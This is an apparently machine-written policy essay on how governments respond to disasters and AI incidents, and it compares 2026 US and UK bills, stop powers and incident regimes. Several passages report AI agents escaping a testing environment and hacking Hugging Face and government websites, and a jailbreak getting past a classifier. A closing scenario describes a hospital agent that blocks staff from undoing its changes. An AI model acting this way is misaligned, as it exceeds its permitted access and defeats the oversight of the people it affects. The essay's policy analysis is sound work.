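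*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by the historian Edward Balleisen and three colleagues at Duke University, contains ten case studies of how industrial democracies responded to offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, along with essays on how people perceive risk and explain disasters. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that disguised inaction to new disclosure duties, tighter standards and the break-up of regulators. The same shock could lead to different results in different countries, as Fukushima did in Germany and the United States. The editors concluded that much of the response depends on which explanation of the crisis prevails, and they recommended standing expert bodies to investigate causes.

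The book covers only widely remembered crises, so its cases cannot show how often a serious accident changes nothing.

### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, a small town in Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The depot had kept the fertiliser in wooden bins in a wooden building without sprinklers.

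President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not publish a stronger accident-prevention rule until January 2017, a week before he left office. The rule required outside audits and root-cause investigations after accidents, and made some industries consider safer technology. The Trump administration delayed the rule, but a court struck down the delay in 2018. The administration then rescinded most of the new requirements in 2019. The Biden administration restored many of them in March 2024. A year later, with Trump back in office, the EPA announced it would reconsider that version too.

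The 2024 rule gave plants until May 2027 to meet its main requirements. Even if the rule survives, those requirements will have taken 14 years to become binding.

None of these versions covered ammonium nitrate. The depot came under the EPA's programme because it also stored ammonia, which did not explode. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident, urged the EPA to add ammonium nitrate to its list, but it never did. In 2015 Texas passed a modest law on storing the fertiliser, which addressed the cause more directly than any federal measure.

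The West explosion killed firefighters, drew national news coverage and had a cheap remedy, but reform still stalled. One reason is that the EPA acted by regulation, which the next administration could reverse without Congress. Another is that the cause was disputed. In 2016 federal investigators concluded that somebody had started the fire deliberately, and the EPA cited this when it rescinded the rule. The finding was a weak argument for rescinding the rule, since sprinklers and concrete bins would also help against arson. But it gave opponents a different account of the disaster, as *Policy Shock* would have predicted.

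### When disasters lead to treaties

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, looked at whether "warning shots" lead to international agreements. It defined a warning shot broadly, as any event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to policymakers and the public. Its main cases were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19. An agreement was more likely if five conditions held:

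- a trusted international body already existed;
- the cause was clear;
- the harm crossed borders;
- the major powers' interests were aligned;
- a remedy was ready.

Chernobyl met all five. Workers in Sweden detected the fallout, and nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Governments agreed on two conventions within five months. Fukushima had the same severity rating but produced only a non-binding action plan.

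Chemists published the ozone theory in 1974, and the industry resisted controls for a decade. By the time scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations body had a framework in place and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Covid-19 did far more damage than either, but the origin of the virus remained in dispute and governments competed for vaccines. The resulting treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

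The Option Space calls its conditions a rough map, not a predictive model. With five conditions and only a handful of famous cases, almost any outcome could be explained afterwards. Still, comparing Chernobyl and Fukushima is useful because the technology and the international agency were the same.

An AI incident today would probably meet only one or two of the conditions. Harm could easily cross borders, but investigators might argue for months over whether a model, its user or an attacker had caused it. No international body has the nuclear agency's combination of expertise and standing, and the leading powers are rivals.

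### What has followed AI incidents so far

Two studies have tried to count the responses to harm from AI. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents recorded in a public repository before December 2024. They read cases themselves to develop a list of responses, then used a language model to classify the whole set. The model's classifications matched those of human coders for 87% of the responses the coders checked.

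| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 11% |
| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

The 7% includes companies that changed their own policies. Governments and regulators acted in 54 cases, or 5%.

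Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a larger sample of 9,705 entries from three repositories and could classify responses in 6,893 of them. Depending on the repository, legal, regulatory or enforcement action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of the classified entries, a restriction on the system or its use in 19.5% to 25.2%, and outright denial or evasion in only 3.3% to 4.4%.

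The two studies' figures for how often governments respond are not directly comparable, because the studies count different things. The larger figure includes lawsuits, arrests and investigations as well as new rules. It also leaves out entries that mentioned no response. Counting those entries as cases without legal action lowers the share to between 24% and 32%.

Neither study measures legislation well. Popchanovska and colleagues used a single news article for each entry, usually the earliest, which could not report a law passed a year later. News outlets also cover lawsuits more than repairs made quietly inside a company. Both errors affect the totals, so the safest conclusion is that companies usually make a statement, officials quite often investigate, and new laws are rare.

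There are exceptions. South Korea banned the possession and viewing of sexually exploitative deepfakes after a scandal in its schools, and Taiwan changed its criminal code to deal with deepfakes. In both cases the victims were easy to identify, and legislators could treat the harm as an ordinary crime by a user, without regulating developers. Italy's data protection authority, which already had the power to intervene, acted even faster in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring after correcting several of the violations.

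Most incidents in these repositories are far smaller than the accidents in *Policy Shock*, so the fact that few of them led to legislation is weak evidence of what would follow a disaster.

### Three bills in Congress

The events of 2026 are a better test because members of Congress already had proposals when the public learned of a serious incident in July. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission declined to support it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

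On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, the same representatives introduced the core of that draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the 10²⁶ compute threshold must publish reports and disclose incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its AI spending exceeds $10 billion, it must hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessments. About five companies would fall into that top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

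The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including its use inside the company, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The government would bear the burden of proof and would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. This is a better design than the AI Kill Switch Act's open-ended orders. But the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so the Secretary probably could not have used the power against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The bill would still have required a report of the breach within 72 hours, because it counts any loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

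The July text has other weaknesses. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as training methods improve. The bill gives the new office no money and no power to demand documents.

Progress then stopped. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, pressed for a vote on their own bill, a campaign that *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) treats as unusual. Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills by a fast-track procedure (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

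The proposals nevertheless became stronger. Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full draft about two weeks later. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

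| Bill | Approval before release | Who tests models | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No general requirement and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Trahan (Democrat) |
| MONITOR Act | Required for advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

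Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing regime in the full sense. The SAFE AI Act comes close, and goes further in two respects. Its tests would apply before a company used a model internally, which matters because the model mainly responsible for the July breach had never been on sale. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight.

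The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have relied on such a provision. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead uses fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, which go to the government rather than to victims.

None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. In July, the FRONTIER Act would still have overridden California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act on transparency, audits and incident reports.

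### How much the July incident caused

Some sponsors encouraged the view that this sequence was a response to the Hugging Face breach. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had escaped its testing environment "just this week." Lieu and Moran cited the breach as a reason for their kill-switch bill.

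Most of the FRONTIER Act was already seven weeks old when OpenAI disclosed the breach. The June draft included audits, safety reports and incident reporting. The same six representatives released the draft and introduced the bill, so the breach added no sponsor. Between June and July, they shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, narrowed the override of state laws and added the power to suspend a model. The printed text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's disclosure, which is too little time to write a scheme of provisional and final orders.

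The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June more likely prompted the new power. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary's order would have been the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to the improvised use of export controls. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in Washington's attitude earlier, to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April.

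The incidents probably had more influence on what came later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justified binding rules by pointing to models that "hack other companies' systems". By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had reached American and Australian government websites, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace. Nobody can separate the effect of the July breach from the effects of these other events.

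On 9 September, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, so, as with Kefauver's bill, the proposals came before the event that helped them. The legislature might well have passed the two California bills anyway.

### Why none of the bills is law

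Part of the answer is that legislation takes time. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 to pass the main American law on the financial crisis. The MONITOR and SAFE AI texts are only days old, but the present Congress ends in early January and every unfinished bill lapses with it, so the sponsors will have to start again.

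A lack of time doesn't explain why bills that had cleared committee never reached a vote. Observers have offered five other explanations, some with much stronger evidence than others.

The best-supported explanation is that **executive action took the place of a statute**. In September, President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" and signed the voluntary accord with developers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to his opposition. Republican leaders, who decide what reaches the floor, had little reason to schedule a bill that their own president might veto, and they could cite the accord instead.

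**Disputes over state law** hurt the bill until November. Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance. The advocacy group ARI objected to the narrower July version too, and to its lack of protection for whistleblowers, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Dropping the override met the main complaint but may have lost Republican votes. Obernolte, who led the bill in July, has not joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. It is still unclear whether the disputes over state law were the main obstacle to the bill.

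**The absence of visible victims** is a less convincing explanation for inaction than it seems. Three Mile Island killed nobody but permanently changed American nuclear regulation. It did frighten many local people into leaving home, which the theft of some data from a software company could not do. The larger difference is that in 1979 a regulator could already act without a new law. The public does not seem indifferent either. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut a model down, although people often support a measure in a poll without basing their vote on it.

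Rivalry with China comes up in nearly every speech, including those of the bills' supporters. Houchin argued that America needs both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries. Because both sides use this argument, it cannot explain much by itself, though it does make a long pause harder to win support for.

**Company lobbying** surely matters, but its effect is the hardest to measure. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected the June draft to fail, partly because some in industry opposed it. Hashim feared that Anthropic's own draft, which he judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, could use up the political opportunity for something stronger. Since the president already opposed regulation, it is unclear how many votes the companies needed to change.

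If the first explanation is right, the new Congress in January will not settle the matter. Democrats will control it, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the bills should at least get votes. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act. Even if that act passed, most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would apply almost at once.

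### Whether to wait for a disaster

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has described a conversation in which the head of an AI company said he expected governments to regulate only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The remark is second-hand and comes from one executive. The prediction is already wrong if "regulate" includes duties to assess and report risks, because Europe, California and New York have laws that impose them. It could still prove right about a federal licensing law.

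Even a disaster may change less than expected. The two conventions that followed Chernobyl dealt with warning other countries and helping them after an accident. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants came only in 1994. Operators kept the site's other reactors running, and the last one closed in 2000.

There is still a respectable case for waiting. Legislators who act on one incident tend to write rules for that incident, and Congress may not return to the subject for decades. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody knows enough to control a young technology wisely, but that control has become slow and expensive by the time its harms are clear. A law that relied on training compute alone, as many proposals did in 2023, would have become outdated. Strict rules can also protect large companies from new competitors that cannot afford to comply.

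Waiting often doesn't produce evidence, although this case assumes it does. The operators at Three Mile Island never learned about Davis-Besse, and OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and let the test continue. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that want better evidence should first adopt rules that produce it, such as reporting duties. That seems right. A legislature can reasonably postpone detailed safety standards until it knows what they should require, but the same uncertainty is a reason to require incident reporting and grant powers of investigation now.

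### Which responses are most likely

The table gives estimates of how likely each of the four responses would be in the United States within a year of an incident. A small incident harms a few people or one company and kills nobody. A medium one kills several people or does hundreds of millions of dollars of damage. A very large one passes the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic risk. Informal demands count, so the classifier Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned would qualify as a backfit.

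| Response | Small incident | Medium incident | Very large incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-policing | 80–95% | 85–95% | Over 90% |
| Backfit | 10–30% | 30–60% | 60–90% |
| Capability-specific rule | 5–15% | 15–40% | 35–70% |
| Pause across several developers | Under 5% | 5–20% | 40–75% |

Self-policing comes first in every column because it needs no law and companies have an immediate reason to be seen acting. Those reasons make it likely but don't show that it would be enough. Backfits come next because they concern the system that failed, so officials can say what they want changed. Backfits followed Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX crashes and, in the United States, Fukushima.

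A capability-specific rule takes longer because someone must define the capability and build a test for it. The government needed more than three years to replace its pause on virus research with a framework. AI officials would start with a classified cyber test already under development, so they could move faster after a cyberattack than after an incident involving, say, a pathogen.

A pause moves from last place to third in the ranking after a very large incident. Governments stopped new approvals or existing operations across an industry after Three Mile Island, the Deepwater Horizon spill and, in Germany and Japan, Fukushima. No American agency has clear authority to impose such a pause on AI developers. But OpenAI accepted an informal request in June to hold back one model, and several companies might accept similar requests after a catastrophe.

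These ranges are judgements based on about a dozen accidents in other industries and one year of events in AI, and another careful reader of the same evidence could differ by 20 percentage points on most of them. Self-policing's first place and the rarity of a pause after a small incident are fairly secure, but the order of the other three responses after a very large incident would depend on who was president, whether the cause was clear within weeks, and whether a usable draft law was ready. A European ranking would put backfits higher for small and medium incidents, because the Commission can already demand changes to a model on the market.

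## Preparing institutions before an incident

Congress strengthened drug law within three months of the thalidomide story breaking because Senator Kefauver already had a bill. A government that expects a serious AI incident can also prepare by enacting the necessary legal powers, hiring staff and agreeing who decides what before it has to make same-day decisions.

The table lists eight measures and a past failure that each might have prevented or limited.

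| Measure | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Graded stop powers with fast court review | In June 2026 officials used export law, and two models went offline for everybody |
| Restart criteria written beforehand | Japan's conditions for restarting reactors kept changing |
| Standing investigator | METR studied the Hugging Face breach on terms it had to agree with OpenAI |
| Staff able to test models | Nobody independent publicly settled whether the Fable 5 jailbreak mattered |
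| Draft rules kept ready | Officials took 38 months to replace the pause on virus research |
| Sunset clauses with mandatory review | Britain's rules for heavy steam engines still applied to light cars in the 1890s |
| Exercises | OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the June alert and let the test continue |
| Contact points abroad | Swedish workers detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union had told anyone |

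### Two plans for the whole sequence

Ortega divides an incident regime into three phases. In the preparatory phase, a developer writes its national security case. In the rapid-response phase, the developer calls an agency on a line staffed 24 hours a day and describes what happened, what harm resulted and what it has done so far. The agency coordinates containment. In the hardening phase, the agency investigates and orders changes.

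Ortega illustrates this with a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would resist jailbreaks, so the event counts as an incident. The developer calls the agency after six hours, and the agency warns the grid and passes the criminal's details to the police. Twenty days later, with the danger over, the agency obtains the full log of the criminal's requests and finds that a new jailbreak got past the classifier. It varies the jailbreak's wording to learn which parts mattered, then turns the successful versions into a test that all developers must run before release.

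That last step is the best part of the plan, because it quickly protects other companies' customers after an incident at one company. The plan has gaps, some of which Ortega acknowledges. Developers have a reason to make few claims, because fewer events can then contradict them. The agency may therefore need to review each case before release. Ortega leaves open how the regime would cover open-weight models and whether the agency would have the technical skill for such work. The plan also doesn't set conditions for ending an emergency restriction.

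Zhang and colleagues start from China's Emergency Response Law, which has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues would add frontier safety policies like those many developers already publish. During an emergency, cloud companies could cut off a runaway model's hardware. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse past incidents and near misses.

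Zhang and colleagues focus mostly on prevention, which depends on developers keeping their promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Both facts support their conclusion that the law should require such policies.

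### Stop powers and restart criteria

Officials who have only one drastic power must either use it or do nothing. A law with graded powers would let them start by disconnecting an AI agent from an essential service. They could then suspend one capability, then one model, and finally pause several developers' releases. Each further step would require stronger evidence and approval from a more senior official.

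British politicians argued about such powers for much of 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed letting ministers take the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The power would apply only if an important computer system had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

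The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would need secure communication lines and regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The American AI Kill Switch Act lacks this condition. If ministers enforced an order by closing premises or switching off systems, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

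The amendment had 11 other sponsors from several parties. ControlAI, a campaign group that worked on the proposal, points out in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence. However, the definition appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report, so it would not trigger any power. The emergency powers cover only AI available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which would leave out a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. Closing a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks unconnected to the incident.

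Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused in September on the grounds that a block inside Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. That argument works well for criminals, who can use a foreign server, but poorly for an agent that is damaging a British hospital, because disconnecting the agent protects the hospital wherever the model runs.

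Ministers seem to have partly accepted this. In early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Government amendments in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let a minister order an essential service to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's product. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, name the supplier and normally give reasons. It would also require a risk to national security, so the power might not cover an ordinary malfunction.

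China took a similar approach in early 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through its companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues recount that officials warned the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data, and quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Restricting use is one of the few kinds of order that can work on an open-weight model.

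Graded powers can go wrong if the lower steps become too easy to use. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that a clause introduced in October would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test foreign developers' models, and that Parliament had little time to examine the clause. Smith cites research finding that 7% of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers intend the October amendment to help prevent repeat incidents and will consult industry on further regulations. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November.

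Fast court review would restrain officials, but only if judges hear both sides. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance hears mainly from the government. By 2012 it had rejected only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications, although it sent others back for changes. A court reviewing AI orders would need its own technical adviser, a judge on call, and lawyers with security clearance to argue the developer's case.

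Restart criteria are hard to write in advance because, as Bickwit noted in 1979, nobody can list the repairs before understanding the accident. A legislature can still set general conditions. For example, it could require that the developer has found every running copy, that an outside tester has confirmed the repair, and that staff can stop the system within minutes. The regulator would add specific repairs once investigators identified the cause. If investigators never identified it, a rigid list would keep a useful system off indefinitely, so the law should allow a limited restart under close supervision after perhaps 60 days.

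### Investigators and testers

A standing investigator may have little to do between serious incidents, in which case good engineers will leave and the finance ministry will question the expense. The investigator should therefore use that time to investigate near misses, which would also keep its skills current. Fixed terms would make it harder for a government to dismiss the investigator's members during an awkward inquiry, as happened to members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

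The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records ideas that attracted notable support at a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025, but does not claim a consensus. One finding was that government AI institutes have the technical expertise that regulators lack, but not the regulators' enforcement powers. Developers voluntarily give the institutes early access for testing and might stop if the institutes could punish them.

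Even with more than 100 technical specialists, Britain's AI Security Institute depends on this goodwill. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October that officials had spent weeks working with developers and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

The Future Society recommends keeping the two functions separate and connecting them formally. This is sensible for routine testing, but after a serious incident the testers should have a legal right to access the model, because a developer facing lawsuits may no longer want to cooperate. The testers also need strict safety rules of their own. Earlier, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) listed the institute itself among the organisations that had reported agents exceeding their operators' intentions that summer.

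Neither group can do much if nobody knows where a faulty system is running. The Future Society therefore wants governments to keep registers of AI in high-stakes services, listing each system's developer, intended use and later modifications. Developers of the most powerful models would also give regulators confidential records of how they use those models internally.

### Draft rules and laws that expire

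A government could keep a draft rule for each major danger, with a definition, a test and a list of safeguards, and fill in the details after an incident. Such drafts go out of date quickly. Narayan told Parliament that, in tests by the AI Security Institute, the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become about 28 times longer in two years (2^(24/5)), so officials would need to revise a draft on hacking at least twice a year.

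A ready-made rule may also address the wrong cause. Ortega cites American pilot training as a precedent for strengthening rules after an incident. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration raised the minimum flying time for co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500. But both pilots on that flight already had more than 1,500 hours.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that legislators have to act after a financial crisis before anyone understands its causes, so they adopt whatever proposals are available, including ones that advocates drew up for other reasons. She had earlier criticised the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Research available at the time suggested that several of the Act's rules on company boards and auditors would not help investors.

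In the American system, opponents can block a bill at many stages, including a bill to repeal an existing law, so mistaken laws last. Romano recommended that laws passed in a crisis expire after a few years unless legislators, who should know more by then, review and renew them.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied that the public loses interest after a crisis, but the industry does not. A sunset clause then makes a law's supporters win the same vote again, without the crisis that helped them the first time.

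A safety programme that depends on renewal can lapse even when nobody has shown that it is unnecessary, as happened with American chemical security. From 2007 the government inspected high-risk chemical plants to check their protection against terrorists, under a law that Congress renewed several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it again, but one senator objected to a fast-track vote, the Senate left for its summer recess, and the programme lapsed.

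The right interval between reviews depends on how well reviewers can tell good laws from bad ones. Suppose a good law has a 90% chance of renewal at each review, a bad one has a 50% chance, and legislators never repeal either between reviews.

| Review | Sound law in force after ten years | Flawed law in force after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 59% | 3% |
| Every five years | 81% | 25% |
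| Never | 100% | 100% |

Frequent reviews remove almost all flawed laws but also a large share of sound ones, so the parts of an AI law should be treated differently. Duties to report incidents and powers to investigate them should be permanent, because later reviewers will need the evidence. Restrictions on particular capabilities should expire within months, since they become outdated soonest and a regulator can renew them without a vote in the legislature. The law could require a vote on emergency powers every three years but keep them in force if the legislature failed to hold one, so that a single objector could not end them by delaying the vote.

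Renewal can become a formality too. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, yet presidents have renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Each review should therefore include an independent report on what the measure has prevented and what burdens it has imposed.

### Exercises and contacts abroad

The Future Society says that many organisations have never tested their incident plans. Staff may have forgotten their training, or the models may have changed so much that the procedures no longer work. The Future Society would require developers to show, before releasing any high-risk system, that they can respond to an incident. American nuclear plants already rehearse a major accident with state and local authorities every two years.

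A useful AI exercise would give the duty officer incomplete evidence and measure how long they take to decide. It would also include problems, such as a wrong phone number for a developer or a company that disputes the order. If organisers write the script so that everybody succeeds, the exercise will create false confidence. Acting on the lessons also requires money and a deadline. In July 2004, officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane flooding New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, when much of the follow-up planning was still unfinished.

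The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than those governments normally handle. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, keep a contact point available day and night. In a similar network for AI, each contact would need the authority to reach a developer's duty staff and have them preserve evidence. Most of The Future Society's experts favoured common international practices, but some doubted that countries with such different interests could agree on them. Maintaining a list of working contacts requires much less agreement than a treaty.

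A contact point can leak secrets or pass a rival government the details of a software flaw. Telecompaper reports that Britain plans to share information under its bill only with European partners and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. That protects sensitive details but excludes China and its open-weight developers. Governments could include rivals in a narrower channel that carries warnings without technical details.

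### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this effort is misdirected. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should prepare by making society more resilient and should avoid controlling who can build or use powerful models. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly.

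Narayanan and Kapoor have two main objections to control. First, a model often lacks the information needed to detect misuse. If someone asks it for a persuasive email, the request doesn't reveal whether the person is selling shoes or committing fraud, whereas an email provider can see that the sender has written to 10,000 strangers. Second, controls are brittle. They get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and they leave the technology with a few companies, so one company's failure affects more people. They therefore prefer stronger defences, competition and open models.

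British experience offers some support. Narayan reports that government experts in two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments' software. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and called for urgent investment in resilience. But MPs can also reject resilience measures. In June they voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

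Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on speed. If a hospital takes a year to replace an old system, and the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, those tasks will be about five times longer by the time the new system is ready. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to test every repair before installing it. Backups also can't undo a permanent loss of control, and slow adoption gives little protection against a developer's own tests, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

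A backup from a second supplier also does not help much if it uses the same AI model as the main system. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system has a 2% chance of failing in a year, and the backup fails 5% of the time when staff need it. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1%. But if both systems run on the same model, and half of the main system's failures come from that model and disable the backup too, the chance rises to about 1.05%, or 2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05).

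Both programmes include incident reporting, technical expertise inside government and protection for whistleblowers. Circuit breakers, which The Future Society borrows from stock exchanges, should suit both as well. An exchange halts trading automatically when prices fall too far, and a hospital could similarly disconnect an AI agent that cancels too many appointments. The programmes differ on licences, pauses and restrictions on open models. A government can start on the shared measures without first deciding how dangerous AI will become.

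Resilience also affects when a stop order is worthwhile. In the break-even formula, a backup lowers both the cost of the stop and the loss from another incident. If it halves the cost and cuts the loss by four-fifths, another incident has to be 2.5 times as likely to justify a stop as it would without the backup. A well-prepared hospital system would therefore give the regulator less reason to use its powers, but the regulator would still need them.

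### A timetable for a hospital incident

Suppose 40 hospitals in five British cities use an AI agent to book appointments and assign operating theatres. A local software company built the agent on a model that a Californian developer hosts. At 6 a.m. on a Monday, the agent starts cancelling appointments and blocks staff from reversing the changes. By 9 a.m., 12 hospitals in three cities have lost their schedules. The cause could be a hacker, a fault in the local company's software or the model itself. Suppose also that Britain has a licensing regime and all eight measures in place.

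| Deadline | Who decides | Decision | Trigger for widening | Trigger for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Health ministry | All 40 hospitals disconnect the agent and use saved schedules | The agent has changed anything outside scheduling | Each hospital meets the restart criteria |
| First day | Regulator's duty officer | Suspend the agent for all customers and preserve the evidence | Another agent on the same model shows the fault | The order lapses after 72 hours unless renewed |
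| Three days | Head of the regulator | Renew the suspension, and choose whether to cover the model too | Testers reproduce the fault without the local company's software | A judge ends it within a week, or the repair passes |
| 30 days | Head of the regulator | Require human approval for mass cancellations by any hospital agent | Testers find the fault in agents used by other services | The rule lapses at six months unless renewed |
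| 30 days | Minister | Decide whether to pause new releases | Two developers' models have the fault and neither has a repair | The pause lapses after 14 days unless renewed |
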